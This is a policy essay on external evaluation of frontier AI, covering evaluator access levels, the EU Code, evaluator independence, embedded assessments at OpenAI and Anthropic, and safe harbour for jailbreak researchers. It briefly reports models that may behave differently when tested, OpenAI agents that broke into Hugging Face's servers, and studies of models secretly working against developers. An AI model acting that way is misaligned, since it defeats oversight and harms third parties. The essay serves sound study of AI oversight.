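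This is a good reply for systems that have been in use for some time. But a frontier model has no such records before release, and waiting for someone to attempt a biological attack is not an acceptable way to collect them. The auditor is also satisfied with any system that consistently passes a good set of tests, whatever its underlying reasoning. That standard is less reassuring for a model that may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently.

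*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access and works the same way for any kind of model.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (ALs), each including everything in the level before. These levels describe what an evaluator can use, unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

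| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Outline of the training data, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), assurances about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
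| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, classifier responses | Also the set-up of tools and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to classifiers | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, safety training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

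The paper matches these levels to three standards in the EU Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. It places AL2 at the state of the art because developers have already provided most of what it contains at some point. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with design details. It places AL3 beyond the state of the art because Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. They relied on public information, so developers may have given some evaluators more access than anyone has disclosed.

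"Best practice" is a misleading name for AL1 because much actual practice falls below it. For example, a developer that gives evaluators a helpful-only model for one week has not reached AL1.

Charnock and colleagues also regard AL1 as the minimum that the Code requires for frontier models. This seems too low for a model with dangerous capabilities. Appendix 3.2 of the Code calls for at least state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as an example, but an AL1 evaluator cannot fine-tune. They caution that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

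### What the EU Code promises evaluators

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, Appendix 3.4 lists the resources that a signatory must give its own evaluation teams. Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must also receive adequate resources of these kinds:

- **Access.** This includes activations, gradients, raw outputs, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate".
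- **Information.** Evaluators receive the model's specification and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
- **Time.** They need enough to design or adapt the tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Other resources.** The computing budget must allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Evaluators also need enough staff and engineering support, partly to catch bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable. A signatory may accept an external evaluator's word that it has enough staff.

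The Code's wording on the 20 business days is weaker than "requires," the word Charnock and colleagues use. A developer could justify ten days for a familiar automated test that takes two days to run. It would struggle to justify four days for a new test of biological risk, because under the Code the time depends on how new the method is.

The phrase "as appropriate" leaves similar room for argument about access. Suppose a developer lets its own team study a model's activations for three months but allows an outside evaluator only to query the model for 20 business days. This isn't automatically a breach, because the Code entitles both teams to adequate resources but doesn't require equal ones. However, Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe both teams' access in its report to the AI Office, or to have the outside evaluator tell the Office directly what access it had. The Office can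 then ask why the developer's team needed activations to assess the risk if the outside evaluator did not.

Measure 3.5 requires separate access after release, so that outsiders can help monitor the model. For each systemic risk, the signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must also get both versions' chains of thought, where available. The signatory can provide access through a remote interface, on its premises or on hardware it supplies, or it can publish the weights. A model is exempt for any risk on which it counts as similarly safe or safer.

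Evaluators apply for this access, and the developer must publish its criteria for choosing them. The developer may admit more evaluators to the public version of the model than to the helpful-only version. The measure also restricts retaliation against evaluators. It doesn't mention activations, gradients or fine-tuning, or set a minimum number of evaluators. A developer that admitted two university laboratories for each risk might comply, depending on what the AI Office considers adequate.

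Charnock and colleagues argue that if the measure requires signatories to provide a helpful-only model once the product is on sale, they should probably provide it before release too, because the cost and security risk are similar. The argument is strong because test results are more useful while the developer can still delay the release.

### Matching a red team to an attacker

In Practice 4.2 of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. It also says the team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker could.

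A hypothetical criminal group of five people could work on a model for 26 weeks, or 130 person-weeks, while a red team of three people with four weeks has only 12. The developer probably won't pay for another 118, but the draft suggests that the developer could compensate by giving the team more access than the criminals would have, or by dividing a complex task into parts and letting the team attempt each separately.

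If the red team fails even with more access than criminals would have, the safeguard is probably strong against them. If it succeeds, the developer still has to work out whether the criminals could have done the same without the extra access. The Institute advises developers to consider each level of access an attacker might have and find the lowest one at which the red team succeeds.

The right level of access also depends on how the developer plans to release the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers, most attackers will have only the public interface. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model, so a red team limited to queries would prove very little.

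Practice 4.1 applies the same idea to tests of capability. If an attacker could put more effort into drawing out the model's capabilities than the evaluators did, the developer should account for the gap when interpreting the test results. The practice does not specify how. A developer could add a margin to the score, but any figure it chose would be partly a guess.

The EU Code uses a similar yardstick in Appendix 3.2, which requires evaluations to at least match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers. But the list of resources in Appendix 3.4 also covers risks that involve no attacker. If the risk is that a model will evade its developer's control, there may be no criminal group to match, and an evaluator using NIST's yardstick would have little idea what to ask for.

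### Access and security

The main objection to deeper access is that it makes leaks more likely. An evaluator could lose or steal the weights, or carry trade secrets to another developer it also works for. Even limited internal data can be sensitive, because a skilled evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and design from its log-probabilities. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to prepare a real cyberattack.

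Remote access through a controlled interface can address the worry about weights by keeping them on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which evaluators write their tests on a mock version of the model and the developer runs them on the real one. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, can protect the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried an enclave with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Casper and colleagues caution that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem.

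On-site testing avoids much of this difficulty, and other industries already use it. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. In AI, evaluators can work on the developer's machines in a supervised room, with no way to take files out. But the developer may be able to watch the tests and learn how to pass them next time, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent this.

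Vetting and contracts address the risks posed by people who are given access. Under Appendix 4.4 of the Code, signatories must carry out background checks on employees and contractors who might reasonably gain access to unreleased weights. An evaluator who only sends queries would not need a check under this provision. Confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than outside evaluators, since competitors regularly try to hire them, but acknowledge that a developer may have less influence over an outsider's behaviour than over its own staff's.

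None of these measures fully deals with dangerous outputs. A biologist who reads a helpful-only model's answers may remember them, wherever the weights are stored. Developers can limit such tests to a few vetted specialists, but then fewer people can check the results.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks of AL2 with existing safeguards. They suggest the benefits of expanding access may outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This willingness is weak evidence about deeper access, because companies usually choose the terms of those assessments. The technical case for AL2 is stronger, since developers can provide both fine-tuning and log-probabilities through a remote interface.

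Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, developers must consider the security risks of deeper access and put suitable protection in place for the evaluations. A developer might cite the security risks to refuse access to activations, but the requirement for protection suggests that it should first look for a secure way to provide them, such as a supervised room.

Evaluators can work on a developer's premises and still have limited access. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had come to attack the AI company Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often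 unreliable. They could study what OpenAI's agents had done, but not test whether the same model would do it again in a similar situation.

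## What makes an evaluator independent

Under the EU Code, only evaluators independent of the developer can carry out the external tests that Appendix 3.5 requires. The Code defines independence in one sentence, which leaves it unclear whether evaluators in several common arrangements count as independent. The definition also doesn't mention the form of dependence that evaluators complain about most, which is needing the developer's permission to access the model.

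### The Code's definition

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code sets two tests for an "independent external" person or organisation. It must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries or associates. It must also be free from the signatory's control when reaching conclusions or making recommendations, with protections that include "contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies".

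The glossary does not define "dependence". On a strict reading, any payment from the developer makes an evaluator financially dependent. On a looser reading, an evaluator is dependent only if losing the money would seriously harm it. The looser reading fits the text better because the drafters could have written "interest" instead, as the Illinois legislature did, and because Appendix 3.4 expects developers to supply evaluators with computing budgets and engineering support.

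Operational dependence presumably means the evaluator could not function without the developer's staff, software or premises. It can't mean every use of the developer's equipment, because evaluators often have to test an unreleased model on the developer's servers. An evaluator would be dependent in its management if, for example, the developer appointed half of the evaluator's board.

"Associates" is also undefined. In accounting, an associate is a company that an investor can significantly influence but doesn't control, usually through a stake of at least 20%. Under that definition, an evaluator that depended on grants from a start-up in which the developer owned 30% would fail the test. A looser definition might also cover the developer's business partners, such as the company that rents it computing power.

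To pass the test of control, an evaluator needs both contractual safeguards and a conflict-of-interest policy, however independently it acts in practice, because the test lists them after the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum. The Code doesn't specify what either must contain. A useful contract might stop the developer from ending access because it dislikes a draft, and a useful policy might keep staff who own shares in the developer off the project. Appendix 3.5 also prohibits signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission.

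The AI Office's work on scoring evaluators' independence is still provisional, so it could adopt a stricter reading of any of these terms.

### Fees, credits, donors and former employees

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $300,000 to test a model for biological risk. If the evaluator is a non-profit with an annual income of $500,000, it gets 60% of its income from the developer and clearly depends on it. For a consultancy with an annual income of $5 billion, the same fee is 0.006% of income.

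A consultancy that evaluates a developer's models may also hope to sell the developer much larger services. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models, according to CNBC (2026). Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. A sensible test of financial dependence would count all the business between the two companies, since an evaluator may fear losing all of it if it offends the client.

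Free computing credits are harder to classify. Credits for the evaluation itself can't disqualify an evaluator, since the Code requires a computing budget. But if an evaluator also relies on free credits for its own research, a developer could punish it for a critical report by withdrawing them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR wrote that AI companies had given it credits to support its research when it had no formal arrangements with them. METR still gets free use of companies' products, but says it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. It probably passes the Code's test because it has enough money from elsewhere to buy computing time, but a university laboratory with no other budget might not.

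A donor might provide 80% of an evaluator's budget and own $500 million of the developer's shares. A report that cut the developer's value by a tenth would cost the donor $50 million. The evaluator depends on the donor, but it would still meet a literal reading of the definition, because the donor is not the developer, its subsidiary, or an associate in the accounting sense. The developer would have to argue that the evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy was "suitable", which would be difficult if the policy ignored the evaluator's main funder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but a rule about the evaluator's own shares would not cover the donor's.

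The definition is weakest on former employees, because it applies to the evaluator as a whole. A non-profit whose ten researchers all left the same developer last year might not depend on that developer, but the researchers themselves might still depend on it financially. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares for some time. The researchers might also be judging systems they helped build.

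Excluding people who have worked for a developer would rule out much of the available expertise. Appendix 3.4 lists three years' work in a relevant field as one sign that an evaluator is qualified, and because the field is young, many people did that work at a developer. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess during their careers. A waiting period, like the 12 months in California's law on auditors, addresses recent loyalties but not shares an evaluator still holds.

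Personal relationships can also compromise an evaluator's independence. METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. The Code covers these relationships only through the conflict-of-interest policy, which METR says it has recently adopted.

### Why access creates dependence

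An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to give it access to its models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a pre-release test. Evaluators can refuse, but the developer can then find someone else or release the model without them.

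Better access gives an evaluator more to lose by criticizing the developer. An academic who tests a public chatbot through an ordinary account can't see much, but risks little by publishing a harsh paper. An evaluator who works in the developer's office can see a great deal, but would lose that access if the developer ended the arrangement. Such access can hardly count as "operational dependence" under the Code, because then nobody who tested an unreleased model would be independent.

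Developers have good reasons to be selective about evaluators, including security. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably turn away an evaluator with poor security, but it can also use security as a pretext for turning away a critic.

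Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. He said assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both are probably right. A legal minimum would have got SecureBio more time with Astra, but might do little for METR, which has negotiated far more than any legislature is likely to require.

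### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outsiders to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes a team of two METR employees and one researcher from another AI safety non-profit. CNBC calls the third member a contractor, and both descriptions may be accurate. METR said it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the work.

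OpenAI initially gave the team two days on site, then invited it back twice, for six days in total. The investigators could not query the model and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

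METR does well on most of the Code's definition, since it took no fee and could survive without OpenAI. But it needed OpenAI's consent to continue after two days, and needed it again later. There is no sign that this softened the findings. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the team, credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). A less established evaluator in the same position would have had a reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI until its last visit was over.

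### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to do the same, giving evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture that month, and on 15 October it said it had begun giving METR employee-like access as well. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions.

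METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes.

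On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published detailed terms for its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw chains of thought. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks.

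OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It also decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These safeguards make it harder for OpenAI to interfere unnoticed, but they would not help Transluce finish its work if OpenAI refused something important in the fifth week.

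The other three agreements vary:

- **Apollo Research** will work inside OpenAI for four months and study whether models could secretly work against their developer. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.
- **METR** will assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.
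- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training to help debug and align them. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish what it finds.

Goodfire looks the least like an independent evaluator. If it helps correct a model's behaviour and later reports on that behaviour, it is partly reviewing its own work, which California's law forbids auditors to do.

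Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

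OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It also gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data, when an evaluation needs them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, goes further than most critics and doubts that assessments on these terms are independent.

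The critics are right that the access falls short of the pledge, since Transluce itself writes that it is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Independence is harder to judge, because the Code requires an evaluator to be free from control "in reaching conclusions", whereas OpenAI mostly controls what the assessors can examine. Restricting the evidence can still have the same effect as dictating the conclusion. If a developer lets an assessor see only its three best tests, the assessor can honestly report that all three are good. The Code doesn't specify when such restrictions become control, but Transluce's plan to disclose refusals at least lets readers judge for themselves. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but insists that it falls short of the pledge.

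### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors when it fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal design to an outside safety researcher. A week before the firings, its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with this person to disappear.

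In a statement of 9 October, OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and said, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns" (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him only a spoken explanation, about how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers wrote that Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according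 to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang summarized the message to remaining staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

Both sides agree that the dispute involved contact with outsiders, but they disagree about whether the researchers passed on anything they shouldn't have and about OpenAI's motive. The public evidence doesn't settle either question. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for privacy, and OpenAI has not published what it believes the researchers disclosed.

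Whoever is right, OpenAI's employees now have a reason to be careful around evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Even a wholly independent evaluator can learn little if the people it interviews fear for their jobs. The Code's provisions on risk culture mention not retaliating against people who give information about systemic risks to "competent authorities", which probably don't include private evaluators such as METR. METR's October proposal for embedded work would have developers allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if employees trusted that they were private.

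### Who pays

Most of the best-known evaluators are small non-profits. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, though they may pay this over several years. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding. The developers these evaluators assess employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

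METR can more easily refuse a developer's money because it has grown, but few other evaluators could do so. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still lacks a viable business model, and asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

Koivula and Tlaie write that research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. They also cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and missed or ignored its fraud. The research is more mixed than they suggest. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that American companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more signs of manipulating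 their earnings. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Neither study compares auditors paid by the client with auditors paid by someone else, because the company being audited nearly always pays.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories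 then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much was due to payment alone. A measurement of chimney smoke is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about a model's intentions.

### Possible remedies

Pooled fees would separate evaluators' income from any one client. Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Anthropic also prefers pooled or government funding in the long term. The main weakness is that companies could leave a voluntary fund after a few unfavorable reports. Evaluators would still need each developer to give them access.

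**Public funding** would end evaluators' reliance on developers' money, but they would then depend on a government that may cut their budget or want its own country's developers to succeed. It also doesn't guarantee access. AISI is publicly funded and still had to worry in autumn 2026 about whether American companies would share their new models.

**Assignment by a regulator** would take away the developer's choice of evaluator, and the Gujarat experiment gives it some support. The European Commission can already do something close to this when it appoints experts for its own evaluations. American proposals mostly involve licensing instead. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, provides for independent verification organisations. Under the non-profit Fathom's model for such bodies, the government would license them to test whether companies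 meet safety criteria. If developers could choose among the licensed bodies, they could still look for a lenient one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Assignment avoids this problem, but the regulator must know enough to match evaluators to risks.

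**Rotation** limits how close an evaluator can get to one developer. Koivula and Tlaie would require evaluators to move on after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must. Evaluators' knowledge is lost when they leave, which matters more in AI than in accounting because each developer's systems are unusual and change quickly. There may also be few or no replacements, for example if only three organisations can competently test for biological risk and two of them already work for the developer's competitors.

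**Common standards** are the remedy that evaluators can adopt on their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with questions about how an evaluation was done and what conflicts of interest the evaluator had. Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. However, disclosure doesn't give an evaluator bargaining power. SecureBio used the standard to report that it had only four days with Astra, but it did not get more time as a result.

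In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. It also asks developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Using several groups could reduce a developer's leverage over each one, because a developer that dropped one critic would still be evaluated by the others. It would also be expensive, and because there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world, many would soon be working for every major developer at once.

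## Safe harbour for good-faith researchers

A researcher who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account doesn't have to apply to the developer first, but has no agreement that permits the work. The developer can close the account and, in some circumstances, could sue. A safe harbour protects researchers from these consequences if they act in good faith and meet stated conditions. NIST AI 800-1 recommends that developers offer one, and the EU Code requires signatories to protect at least some evaluators.

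### Losing the account

The most likely penalty for researchers is losing access to the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that uncovers flaws, including work on jailbreaks. It also reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research.

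Most details of account suspensions were withheld to protect the researchers, but one case is public. An artist investigated what he called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so repeated suspensions could cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. A suspension can do an academic more harm than this if other projects rely on the same model.

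Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers who chose milder problems, waited for others to go first, or shared findings only with close contacts. This evidence shows that some researchers are afraid, but not how many, because it comes from informal discussions among the paper's contributors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out anyone deterred from the field altogether.

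### Contract and computer-misuse law

Breaking a developer's terms of service is usually also a breach of contract. A developer that sued would normally have to show what the breach cost it, which would be difficult if a student had sent a few hundred forbidden prompts. The developer would therefore be unlikely to make money from the lawsuit, but defending it could still ruin the student financially.

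The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main American computer-misuse law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It allows civil lawsuits as well as prosecutions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in exchange for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose.

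By the same reasoning, a subscriber who asks a chatbot forbidden questions is probably misusing her access rather than exceeding it. In NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly classes jailbreaking and breaking the terms of service as "unauthorized use" and reserves "unauthorized access" mainly for intrusions. That distinction has no legal force, and the law is less favourable to a researcher who returns after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A researcher who opens a second account under another name could be in a similar position.

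When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. Most of the other legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite involve conventional security research and social media rather than tests of AI models.

Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

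The policy is of limited use to AI researchers. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and the department can change it without asking Congress. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin has a "security flaw". Longpre and colleagues extend the department's definition to cover any behaviour that a developer's usage policy prohibits, but prosecutors don't have to accept that broader definition.

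### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Violators can be sued, and a wilful violation for commercial gain can be a crime. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

The 2024 round included a request to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of generative AI, such as tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. According to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), supporters argued that section 1201 stopped researchers from bypassing safeguards such as account authentication. Opponents replied that the exemption was too broad and premature, and that supporters had not explained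 which technical measures the research would circumvent.

Parts of the US government supported the request. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, thought that section 1201 would not apply to most of the proposed research but that some prompts might violate it. It recommended an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research, but without the condition that researchers use lawfully acquired devices or have the system owner's permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also endorsed an exemption.

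The Register of Copyrights recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Register found that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, which came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgment on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

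This reasoning is mostly right about suspensions, since a developer can close an account whatever copyright law allows. It is less help to a researcher who worries about being sued, because the denial leaves open whether a particular prompt would violate section 1201. The Librarian agreed with the Register that Congress and regulators should give the subject more attention. The current exemptions last until October 2027, so researchers can request an exemption again in the next round.

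### Europe

Researchers in Europe face similar uncertainty. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing the access is unauthorised, and has no specific defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally access a computer system "without right" by breaking through a security measure, except in minor cases. Some countries protect researchers, including Belgium, which since 2023 has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without permission, provided they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Like the American policy on prosecutions, the Belgian law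 was written for conventional security flaws, so it might not cover research on a chatbot's dangerous answers.

### Legal and technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two separate commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue. Under their model wording, the developer would:

- make no claim under section 1201
- treat the research as authorised under the CFAA
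- waive any terms of service that would prohibit it
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues

A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's access. A developer that offered only the legal safe harbour could still close a researcher's account after receiving an embarrassing report. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would offer a transparent appeal and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might be against its interests.

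Neither commitment can protect against everything a researcher risks, because some of the decisions are not the developer's to make:

| Risk | Who decides | Can the developer's promise prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | The developer | Yes, with a technical safe harbour |
| Claim for breach of the terms | The developer | Yes, with a legal safe harbour |
| Civil claim under the CFAA or section 1201 | The developer, or someone else whose computer or copyright is involved | Only the developer's own claim |
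| Prosecution | Prosecutors | No, though permission makes a charge of unauthorised access harder to prove |
| Claim for harm to someone else | The injured party | No |

The developer could provide a technical safe harbour in two ways. It could let trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them access keys, with each institution responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Or the developer could suspend accounts as usual and let researchers appeal, ideally to independent reviewers. Approval in advance avoids interrupting the research, but a developer might accept only a few friendly institutions. Any researcher could use the appeal process, but they would lose access until the appeal was decided.

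### What developers offer

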